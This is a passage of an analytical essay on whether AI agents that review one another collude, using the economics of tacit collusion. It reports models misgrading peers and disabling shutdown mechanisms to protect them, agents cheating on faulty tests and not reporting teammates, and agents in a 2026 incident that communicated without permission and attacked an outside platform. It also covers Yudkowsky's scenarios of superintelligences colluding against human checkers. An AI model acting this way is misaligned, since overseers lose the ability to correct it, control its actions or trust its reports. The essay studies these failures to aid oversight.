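The studies by Keppo and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues seem to conflict on patience. Short-sighted sellers competed in the Keppo experiments. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price over 12 runs was 1.69, the same as without that instruction. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. However, the two studies' instructions were very different. Even a patient seller prefers earlier profit if its discount factor, δ, is below 1, whereas a seller with δ at 0 ignores the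 future completely.

Telling sellers not to collude had inconsistent results. In Keppo and colleagues' test with two patient sellers, it lowered GPT-5-mini's price to about 1.04, close to the production cost of 1 and far below the competitive price. The sellers stopped colluding but also stopped pursuing their own profit. A warning reduced high prices in Garra's experiments without eliminating them. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a ban in a different kind of market, where two firms choose how much of two products to sell and can divide the products between them without communicating. The ban did not reduce collusion, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. That study also found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

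The studies also do not establish that the sellers sustained high prices through rewards and punishments. GPT-4's plans fit that explanation, but its prices responded only weakly to a rival's, and the Gemini and Claude sellers seldom responded to a new price cut. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results and point out that a seller in a stable high-price market might still gain by undercutting. To find out, researchers would have to give one seller a different strategy and measure its profit while the others continued to respond.

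## Whether the conditions for collusion hold when AI agents check each other

Pricing programs can keep prices high, but it doesn't follow that AI agents will keep quiet about each other's faults. The argument from pricing to oversight needs six premises:

1. The agents meet repeatedly.
2. Each can see what the other did.
3. Each gains from the other's silence.
4. Something carries over from one round to the next, through memory or through training on the results.
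5. The overseer rewards honest reports too little to break the pattern.
6. No outsider checks the work.

Economists look for much the same conditions in markets. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) add that retaliation must cost a deviating firm more than it gained, and that the other firms must have good reason to retaliate. They caution that theory shows which collusive outcomes are possible, but not whether a particular industry will reach one. Likewise, if all six premises hold for AI agents, collusion is possible but may not happen.

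### Meeting again and remembering

Two coding agents that maintain the same software for months interact repeatedly, unlike a reviewer that a company starts for a single change and then shuts down. But repetition matters only if the agents retain information from one interaction to the next. A model that starts each review with no record of the others could review a worker's code a thousand times and still treat each review as an isolated decision. Agents that keep notes or read a log of past reviews do have such a record.

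Training can also link the rounds if the developer rewards an agent for the later results of its actions. Q-learning, for example, counts later profits when it values today's price. If developers train a checker only on the score of each separate review, its training does not link the rounds.

*On heterogeneous objectives*, a 2015 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example in which two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A stolen cookie is worth 1 to the thief, but if the other agent intervenes, that agent gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Agents that plan for the long run can do better by letting each other steal, just as agents that don't report each other let each other cut corners.

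Christiano then considers stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. At each step, this method makes a small change to the agent that would have improved its score in the situation that arose. Intervening scores 1 and looking away scores 0, so training pushes the agent to intervene, whatever the thief does the next day.

This is mathematically guaranteed only for convex problems, in which steady improvement can't get stuck short of the best solution, and training a large neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano also allows that training might produce an agent with long-term aims. And if a developer rewards the total result of a long project, an agent's silence in one round gets some credit for a clean review in a later round, which restores the link between rounds.

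AI agents may collude even if they interact only once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The models typically defected, but when they were given a score for how similarly the players behaved on a benchmark, they cooperated more as the score rose. If an agent expects a similar agent to make the same choice it does, it can reason that cooperating makes joint cooperation likely. A company can rule out retaliation by starting a fresh copy of one model for every review, but the copies may still have this reason to go easy on each other.

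### Seeing the fault and learning of the report

A pact of silence requires the checker to recognise the fault and the worker to find out whether the checker reported it. If reviews go into a log that every agent reads, the worker can find out easily. If reports go privately to engineers, who fix bugs without saying who found them, the worker can only guess, like the simulated sellers who saw the market price but not their rival's output.

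Often the checker doesn't recognise the fault. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small language model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Training favoured the answers it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason normally.

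The judge could catch these errors. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem and compare results, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown.

### Whether a checker gains from silence

Markets and oversight differ mainly in how colluders gain. When two petrol stations keep prices high, the extra money goes straight from drivers to the stations, and nobody has to design that reward. When agent B ignores the refund bug, the extra refunds go to customers, so B gains only if its silence is rewarded or serves its goals.

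The conditions for collusion might hold when AI agents check each other. If the overseer replaces agents whose work attracts many reports, and each agent both writes and reviews code, then each can help the other by reporting fewer problems. A company could also accidentally give agents a reason to collude, for example by scoring checkers on how quickly changes go live. A checker might also go easy on a peer because it wants the peer to do well, though that is partiality rather than collusion.

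A dedicated checker that writes no code has no faults for the worker to overlook in return for its silence. The worker would have to offer some other favour, as in the bribery models of Tirole and his successors, and the overseer can look for such favours when designing the system. Of the six premises, this is the one an overseer can most easily make false from the start.

### Rewards for reporting and outside checks

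Agents need a pact to stay silent only if reporting is rewarded, and the pact fails if the reward is so large that an agent gains more by reporting than by staying silent. In the earlier numerical example, where cutting a corner gains an agent 1, agents can sustain silence with δ at 0.9 for any reward up to 9.

Developers can also reward a checker for being right instead of for reporting. *V₁* (2026) describes a single model trained both to write code and to judge pairs of solutions. Test cases established which solutions were correct. The model earned a reward for judging a solution only if its score was within 0.2 of the correct score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that limit, it learned to give every solution a middling score, which was never very wrong but didn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

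An outside check works like the arrival of a new competitor. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that firms have less to lose from a price war if an entrant is likely to wipe out their profits anyway. Similarly, agents have less to lose from betraying a pact if somebody else is likely to expose it. Suppose an outside check ends the pact with probability h in each round. The agents' effective discount factor then falls from δ to δ(1 − h). In the numerical example, agents stay silent only if this factor is at least 0.75, so with δ at 0.9, any h above one in six is enough to break the pact, even if the overseer imposes no penalty.

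Evidence from training also supports outside checks, although it concerns errors rather than collusion. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, models that train on rewards they generate themselves eventually get worse. In one run that treated the majority answer as correct, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

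### Three arrangements compared

In any arrangement, the overseer decides the reward for reporting and the use of outside checks. The other four conditions depend on how the agents work together.

| Condition | One review by an agent without memory | Two agents paired for months | Worker and checker trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet repeatedly | No | Yes | Yes, throughout training |
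| Each sees what the other did | The checker sees the work but not the worker's response | Yes, if reviews are open | Not needed, because training adjusts both |
| Each gains from silence | Only if its rewards or goals make it so | Yes, if reports count against both | Yes, if the checker's approval is the reward |
| Something carries over | No | Notes and review records | Changes to the model itself |

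A reward-punishment scheme cannot start in a one-off review. Two agents paired for months most resemble the competing sellers, but a company usually runs them as fixed models. They therefore cannot learn to collude through hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, as the Q-learners did, and would have to reach collusion by reasoning from their notes. That could be much faster, as it was for the language models that set prices, but it also leaves text that an overseer can read.

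The best-documented failures come from training a worker and checker together. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote responses to instructions and also judged, item by item, whether they met the requirements. When the researchers trained it on its own verdicts without safeguards, its true score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps while its measured reward rose, which they call "always-yes collapse". With a separate, fixed checker, training can raise the reward only by producing responses that the checker already scores highly, but when one model plays both parts, training can also make the checker more lenient.

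This isn't collusion in the strict sense, because neither side holds back for fear that the other will retaliate. It is more like one owner buying both petrol stations and being able to raise prices without risking a price war. The remedies are therefore simple. Labelled examples and a penalty for approving failed responses turned the decline into a gain, to 77.0%. A separate, larger checker, which the researchers did not train, brought the score to 84.2%. A fixed copy of the original model prevented the collapse but did not improve the worker, whose score stayed at 73.8%.

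*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains the checker first, freezes it, and then rewards the worker only for answers that are actually correct. Neither the worker nor the checker can then benefit from a more lenient checker.

*V₁* uses the word "collude" for a failure in which the checker still reports the worker's errors. If the checker were also trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the worker could start handing in empty programs. The checker would earn its reward by correctly marking them as wrong, and the overseer would get accurate reviews but no useful programs.

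### Whether more capable systems would find a way

The premises might matter less for AI systems much more capable than people, often called superintelligences. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that overseers could prevent even these systems from colluding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks superintelligences would cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

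Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates a case he made in 2019, lists conditions that make collusion easier: few agents, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated decisions that others can observe, and common knowledge of all this. Collusion is also easier if the scheme can survive a few defectors. Drexler would reverse each condition. Different systems would compete to propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results, and humans would choose among the plans. Each system would know only what its task requires, communicate through few channels, and treat each problem as new. He argues that engineers have good reasons to build systems this way anyway, because diverse critics find more mistakes.

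Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a form of collusion that needs no repetition or memory. One AI designs nanotechnology and another, with different goals, checks the designs. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, for instance by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains by approving. Yudkowsky says that this requires more than human-level intelligence. In his simpler version, the designer hides a new superintelligence in its plans, which will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that AIs with different goals would join forces even if they couldn't read each other's code.

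Drexler put his case to Yudkowsky in a public exchange. Yudkowsky replied that if twenty much smarter entities would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can set things up so that they don't, because they may find a strategy that nobody thought of. Drexler answered that this is not an argument that collusion is inevitable. That claim covers every possible design, so one design that prevents collusion would refute it, and examples of designs that fail do not support it.

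Drexler's logic is right, but an overseer needs to know whether her own design is one of the safe ones. Two copies of the same model that review each other's code and share a log meet most of the conditions he lists as making collusion easier.

They also disagree about how useful weaker systems would be. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that people could keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but doubts that those AIs could protect anyone from stronger ones built months later. Drexler thinks systems limited to particular tasks could plan and build strong defences before then. Christiano's position depends on the agents' goals. He would not rely on agents with long-term goals to do anything except pursue a compromise between those goals. He worries much less about systems trained for immediate objectives, because they have no future payoff to bargain over.

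On a middle view, Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups of agents, but Yudkowsky is right about an unconstrained debate between two agents, where collusion becomes almost certain as they grow more capable. Two debaters need only each other's cooperation to collude, whereas in a large group a single honest critic can expose the scheme. Christiano defends debate by pointing out that two agents with nearly opposed goals have little to gain from a deal. But their goals are never perfectly opposed, since both might gain by changing the setup itself.

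Market theory supports the emphasis on the number of participants. In the simplest model that Ivaldi and colleagues use, n firms can sustain high prices only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. The threshold rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share of the profit to protect and more customers to win by undercutting.

Whether this carries over to reporting depends on which agents see each other's work. If each of five agents in the earlier numerical example can report the other four, an agent that breaks the pact collects four rewards at once, and the required δ rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. If each agent reviews only its neighbour, an agent that breaks the pact collects one reward, and the required δ stays at 0.75 however many agents there are.

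Using diverse critics has limits too. Zhou showed the mathematics model's wrong answers to three small judges from different model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved. They accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Fully independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have accepted about 47%, because each judge alone accepted between 57% and 92%. Different critics might well disrupt collusion, but they can't report faults that none of them recognises.

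No one has yet decisively tested any of the claims in this dispute. The study of similar models slightly supports Yudkowsky, since its agents cooperated because they expected to think alike. But the researchers gave those agents their similarity scores, and the agents did not have to verify a commitment by a rival that had a strong reason to deceive them.

### Whether "collusion" only means cooperation the speaker dislikes

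Some researchers object to the word "collusion". If a monitor alerts human auditors to an agent that is trying to break into a data centre, the monitor and the auditors have cooperated at that agent's expense, and the agent could call this collusion. In practice, training also can't easily remove harmful coordination while keeping the useful kind, because the skills agents learn for coordinating on large coding projects would also help them coordinate against an overseer.

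Several definitions are open to this objection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and treats collusion as undesirable cooperation, much as Idowu and colleagues do. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition for learning agents that is more precise, but critics reply that anyone who loses out can claim to be the victim.

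Other definitions require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, benefits the colluders and harms others. Requiring secrecy would exclude the two petrol stations, whose price boards are in plain view. It might also exclude the OpenAI agents that coordinated attacks through unauthorised channels in 2026, since investigators found little sign that the agents were hiding from humans. Requiring an explicit agreement would exclude even more cases. In one test environment in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

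The reference to the designer's rules is more useful because it gives a fixed standard. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, also ties collusion to the assigned task. It measures regret, which is how far the agents' result falls short of what they could have achieved, but regret alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence.

The strict definition can, because it covers only agents that withhold a worthwhile report to avoid retaliation. It must also specify that the overseer's assignment required the report. Whether agents meet this definition is a question of fact, though a hard one. The monitor that reports the break-in is not colluding, because reporting is its job.

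The definition doesn't settle whether the overseer deserves the agents' loyalty. If a company ordered its agents to report any agent that warned regulators about a dangerous product, and they stayed silent to protect each other, they could be colluding against the company, and many people would approve.

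## What AI agents do when asked to judge or report other AI agents

In several studies from 2026, language models graded another model, reviewed its code, or decided whether to mention that it had cheated. Some models shielded the other model, some said nothing, and some reported almost every fault. None of the studies shows agents agreeing to stay silent about each other's faults, but none gave them much chance to make such an agreement.

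### Grading a peer that a low score would shut down

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, each model worked for a fictional company that asked it to grade another agent. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the design in detail. In one task, the grader read a year of the other agent's revenue and costs and gave it a grade from A to C. The figures showed a loss, which called for a C, and the company would shut down any agent with a C. In another task, the grader marked 20 of the other agent's answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The answers fell short of the 80% pass mark, and failing again meant shutdown.

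A model might give too high a grade because it is a poor grader, so the researchers also ran the same tasks without mentioning shutdown and subtracted the rate of inflated grades in those runs. To use invented numbers, if a model passed the failing agent in 30 of 100 runs with the shutdown rule and in 10 of 100 without it, the effect would be 20 percentage points. A shared blind spot can't explain such a difference, because the grader sees the same answers in both versions and only the consequence of the grade changes.

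The models' notes also suggest that the misgrading was deliberate. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote in its notes that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. It is less clear how often models misgraded. The most striking figure in Fortune's article, 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, is the share of runs in which the model disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer after positive interactions with it, not the share in which it misgraded.

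The researchers varied how cooperative the peer had been by giving each grader a summary of 47 rounds of games it had supposedly played with the peer. In the summary for a "good" peer, both sides had cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the trust score was 9.5 out of 10. The figures were 7 rounds and 5.2 for a "neutral" peer, and 2 rounds and 2.1 for a "bad" one. Across the study's tests, models protected good peers more, but they also protected bad ones. They therefore seem to have been generally reluctant to get a peer shut down, and somewhat more protective of peers that had treated them well.

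Partiality probably explains the extra favour. A reward-punishment scheme is unlikely, because an honest grade would have had the peer shut down, leaving nobody to retaliate. A grader might still have spared a good peer to keep cooperating with it, but the researchers tried to make this less likely by setting the shared history in games unrelated to the grading task.

The comparison mentioned earlier, between grading with and without human monitoring, varied both the monitoring and the threat of consequences. Some graders read that the company reviewed their decisions and would retrain or replace any grader that broke the rules. Others read that the process ran without human oversight. A model that graded honestly only in the first case was able to grade accurately, but it may have responded to the threat rather than to being watched.

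Agents sometimes shield their peers openly. In one run in the follow-up, while moving files between servers, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved a good peer's files against the company's rules. In its closing report to the user, it gave the high trust score and the long cooperative relationship as its reasons.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team doesn't know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that gave the models too broad an idea of harm. The replication mentioned earlier also tested four models with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they protected an AI agent, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and is consistent with an overly broad aversion to harm.

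If that idea is right, whether a grader shields a peer depends heavily on what happens after a bad grade. A code review that sends a bug back for repair harms nobody, so B may have much less reason to shield A than these graders had to shield their peers. The situation would be closer to the experiment if an overseer replaced agents after bad reviews.

### Reporting a teammate that admits to cheating

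Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested what agents do when a teammate confesses. They ran 420 teams across seven models. Each team had three agents built on the same model and a fourth whose behaviour the researchers scripted. Each of the three agents had its own small programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so honest code had to fail it. For example, a function had to follow the standard rule for leap years, but one test passed only if the function treated 1900 as a leap year. To add pressure, the instructions said that the agent had already failed three times.

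After the other three agents had run their tests, the fourth posted that it had cheated to pass its own faulty test and that everyone did so, posted that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, or stayed silent. The researchers also told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat.

When the teammate had confessed to cheating, 31.0% of the agents told to expect an auditor mentioned it in their final report, compared with 29.0% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The model mattered far more, as shown by these counts, which are calculated from the published percentages.

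| Agents that reported the teammate | Told of an auditor | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| The five other models together | 10 of 150 | 8 of 150 |

None of the other five models reported the teammate in more than 20% of cases. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had agents that submitted their work as soon as their tests passed and never opened the teammate's message, so they didn't know about the cheating and can't have been covering it up.

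The silence of the remaining four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus) is harder to interpret. Most of their agents read the message, but between 77% and 98% of them also cheated on their own task, and an agent that reports a teammate for cheating may draw attention to its own cheating. The two Claude models never cheated, so they didn't face this risk. The experiment can't show whether the other agents stayed silent to favour the teammate, to protect themselves, or because they saw cheating as normal and not worth mentioning.

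Some evidence supports that last possibility. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after hearing the confession, compared with 3.4% when the fourth agent had been silent. Several called it the norm of their team, though their only evidence was one teammate's message. The confession also raised the cheating rate from 62.9% to 66.2%, while the honest message lowered it to 55.7%. The messages had a larger effect on models that sometimes cheated and sometimes did not. DeepSeek's agents cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message.

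This is imitation, and it could lead agents to stop reporting behavior they have come to see as normal. But it accounts for little of the cheating in this experiment, since most agents outside the Claude family cheated without any encouragement. Many GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi agents had written the cheat into their code before the teammate spoke.

Nobody had asked the agents to report on each other, and they earned nothing by doing so. Silence may therefore have been the competitive benchmark, meaning what each agent would have done without any agreement. The scripted teammate also could not have punished a report, because it posted once and never reacted to anything.

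The instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks in the chat, but 6.3% did so when they knew an auditor was reading it, compared with 3.2% otherwise. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report problems to. This may also help explain why the auditor barely changed the final reports, since the note said that someone would read the chat but didn't mention the reports.

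The Claude models' willingness to report seems at odds with the peer-preservation study, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 protected their peers. Those models were older, but the stakes also differed. In the peer-preservation study, a bad grade meant the peer would be shut down, whereas Ozer and colleagues' agents had no reason to think a report would lead to that. An overseer shouldn't assume that a model that reports reliably in one setting will do so in the other.

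### What happens after a reviewer rejects a cheat

Vaid's experiments directly tested an AI reviewer. The tasks again contained a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. A reviewer running GPT-5.6 Luna read each submission and accepted or rejected it. It approved only 1 of the 172 cheating submissions.

This result is good news for mutual monitoring, because GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model that readily copies a cheat can still recognise and reject one. The reviewer showed no blind spot for this kind of cheat and no favouritism towards a worker built on the same model. However, it had no shared history with the worker, and a rejection didn't threaten the worker's existence.

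The rejections did not stop the cheating. After each review, another worker saw the cheat in the team's shared record, almost always labeled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 workers (34%) cheated anyway. In a related experiment, only 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty. Even when a reviewer rejects a cheat, cheating can spread if the rejected work stays where other agents can read it.

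Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the code may show agents a method that they would not have found themselves. Both probably play a part. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, which suggests that permission matters. In one comparison, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Permission alone can hardly explain why most agents still copied the cheat after reading that it had led to a penalty.

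Honest warnings reduced cheating more, provided they came early. When a shared record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A warning helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

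Vaid also measured how silence affects the spread of cheating in a larger group. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The researcher planted one cheater and 64 honest agents, which either posted warnings or said nothing. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating where the honest agents had stayed silent, compared with 12% where they had posted warnings. The silent agents were following a script, not colluding, but the overseer still faced more cheating when they said nothing.

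Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next one in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore limit imitation as well as the repeated contact that collusion requires.

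All of this is strong evidence that workers imitate each other. It doesn't show whether leniency also spreads among checkers, because Vaid's reviewers did not read a record of lenient reviews before deciding.

### A team trained on one shared reward

The agents in these experiments ran on models that had already been trained. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) examines how reporting changes while a model is being trained to work in a team. Its agents form a small company in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model, share a message board and can read each other's complete record of work. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. Every agent receives the same credit for the company's overall result, whatever its own contribution.

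At several points in training, the researchers tested the agents in three scenarios: a takeover of control from humans, a cyberattack, and a whistleblowing case involving a doctored safety report. No agents took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99% of the engineer agents refused to sign the doctored report.

In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, the agents began reporting the problem to humans less often, and reporting stayed down. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. Meanwhile, the agents checked each other's ordinary work more often, and the share of runs containing a peer review rose from 40% to 67%.

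Shared rewards could explain both trends. Finding a colleague's mistake improves the company's result, which benefits every agent, as joint bonuses do in Glover and Xue's model. Telling an outsider about misconduct earned no reward in training. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline, but they did not test the idea by adding a reward. The recovery in the whistleblowing scenario also suggests that another factor affected reporting, because the missing reward should have discouraged it there too.

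The agents probably don't have a blind spot, since those that refused to sign a doctored report had evidently noticed something wrong with it. They may favour the company. If so, they would not need a reward-punishment scheme, just as two petrol stations with one owner don't need one to coordinate their prices.

Refusing to take part in misconduct and reporting it are separate behaviours. An overseer who tested only whether agents take part would have found no change in this model during training.

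### The July 2026 incident

In the one large case from practice, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in July 2026, far more than in any of these experiments. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, examines what the agents did next.

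About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to cheat the test's scoring system. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack.

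According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because they were partial to their peers and generally inclined to help them. Participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% after one agent's breakthrough. Imitation may have contributed to this, but the agents may also have been switching to what now looked like the most promising project.

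At least one agent refused to take part, reasoning that what another agent had done was malicious. In the investigators' day-by-day account, no agent alerted a human. Agents did have conventions for objecting to each other, including messages marked "STOP" and "VETO", but they used them to avoid disrupting shared tools. Humans had become aware of trouble because heavy traffic from an earlier set of agents caused an outage on July 4, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI then wiped the system those agents had used to communicate, and within days of the restart new agents had set up another message board.

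These agents' silence differs from B's about the refund bug because they had not been assigned to check each other. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so some of their helpfulness may have been a habit from training, misapplied here.

Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the cooperation well either. Some agents took part in experiments that risked ruining their own chances in the test so that the rest could learn from the outcome. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others with little of their working budget left and argued that they had nothing to lose. An agent about to stop running has little to gain from future favours or to fear from future punishment, yet some of these agents helped.

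The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one write-up, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the action.

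The investigators found no case in which the analysis agents lied, though they could not rule it out. The leniency might have come from partiality, a blind spot that both analysis agents shared, or ordinary error, since the agents also made many unrelated mistakes. Whatever the cause, a second opinion from the same model did not catch the problem, and humans found it by reading the evidence themselves.

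### Why these results can't settle the question of pacts

There is direct evidence of both partiality and imitation. There is no evidence of a reward-punishment scheme, but the table shows that none of these settings met the conditions for one.

| Setting | Likely reason for silence or leniency | Did honest reports pay? | Could the other agent retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a peer | Partiality | Only where the company threatened to replace dishonest graders | No, a failing grade shut it down |
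| Teammate that confessed | Imitation, self-protection or partiality; for GPT-5.6 Sol, an unread message | No | No, it followed a script |
| Vaid's AI reviewer | None, since it rejected nearly every cheat | No | No, the worker never reviewed the reviewer |
| Avalon-M1 | No reward for reporting, perhaps partiality | No | Not tested |
| July 2026 incident | Partiality, perhaps imitation | No | Perhaps, but there was no known report to punish |
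| AI analysts of that incident | Blind spot, partiality or ordinary error | No | No, they read old records |

These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether agents would form a pact if they could. But agents kept quiet about each other's misconduct even where a pact was impossible, so a pact is less necessary to explain such silence.

### An experiment that would test for retaliation

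The forced-report test described earlier could become a proper experiment. Researchers would first show each model a set of known faults in separate sessions and keep only those it reliably recognised, to rule out faults it can't detect. Two agents would then write code and review each other's changes over many rounds, keeping notes. The researchers would plant one of the faults in every change to keep the quality of each agent's work constant.

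Reporting also has to pay. Suppose an agent gains 3 points for reporting the planted fault and loses 10 when the other agent reports the fault in its own work. If both report, each ends the round with 3 − 10 = −7. If both stay silent, each gets 0. An agent that reports while the other is silent gains 3, but if the other then reports in every later round, both get −7 from then on. With δ as the chance of another round, silence holds if

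7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which gives δ ≥ 0.3. A pact could therefore last when the chance of another round is 95%, but not when the agents meet only once. If agents report in single meetings and go quiet in long ones, the silence depends on the future. If they are silent in both, the cause is more likely to be partiality, or the points don't motivate them.

Next comes the forced report. Once a pair has settled into silence, the researchers would replace one of B's reviews with an accurate report of the planted fault. They would divide the pairs into three groups:

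1. A learns that B reported the fault and loses 10 points.
2. A loses the same 10 points but learns that the engineers' own test found the fault.
3. Nothing happens, and the pair carries on as before.

If A is retaliating, its reports about B should rise in the first group only. If they also rise in the second group, that would mean losing points makes A a stricter reviewer in general. In a full reward-punishment scheme, A's reports should also fall again after a few rounds, and B should lose more points over the episode than the 3 it gained. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with A as the one that reports, because den Boer and colleagues' example showed that one seller in a pair can appear to punish while the other never does.

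A simpler check is to tell some pairs of agents that the current round is their last. An agent that kept quiet only because it feared retaliation should then report its partner, while one that favors its partner should still stay silent.

If half of the agents in the first group retaliated and a fifth of those in the second became stricter, the experiment would need about 40 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the nine cents a review that Shen and colleagues paid, 120 pairs reviewing each other for 25 rounds would cost about $540, not counting the code.

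If the pairs never fall silent, there is no pact to disturb. The researchers could then give some new pairs a record in which both agents had already been silent for ten rounds. If those pairs stay silent and retaliate when one agent breaks the silence, agents can sustain a pact that they don't form on their own. An overseer would then need to watch for anything that might start one, such as a period in which a faulty reward function rewarded silence.

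## Detecting collusion from outcomes, behaviour and reasoning

Researchers studying retaliation set up the pairs of agents they test, but an overseer with a thousand pairs already at work must first decide which ones to examine. Competition authorities can't investigate every market either, so they use screens, which are statistical tests that flag patterns more likely under collusion than under independent conduct.

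### How authorities screen for cartels

Some screens test for unusually stable prices. Cartel members need a new understanding each time they change their price, so they may leave it alone even when their costs move. Other screens test for structural breaks, meaning sudden and lasting changes in how prices behave, which the start or collapse of a cartel should cause. Assad and colleagues used similar breaks to work out when petrol stations had adopted pricing software. According to Idowu and colleagues, regulators of electricity markets routinely run such screens, watching for prices that move closer together and for generators that seem to hold back capacity in concert.

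Most figures on accuracy come from public procurement, where firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid usually wins. In a bid-rigging cartel, the members choose the winner and the others submit bids meant to lose. For example, four honest builders might bid 92, 97, 103 and 108 for a job, while a cartel might bid 110, 116, 117 and 117. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 7% for the honest bids and 3% for the rigged ones. In a report on rail procurement, Wallimann, Wegelin and Sticher found that the coefficient of variation was their most important screen for bid rigging. The rigged bids also leave a wide gap between the winner and the runner-up. Swiss Economics' *Detecting Bid Rigging* explains that the intended losers add a safety margin to avoid winning by accident.

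Newer methods train a machine-learning program on many screens, using past cases in which an authority established whether a cartel was operating. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, classified more than 84% of Swiss construction tenders correctly. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* reports correctly classifying 88 to 97% when the researchers both trained and tested the program on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan.

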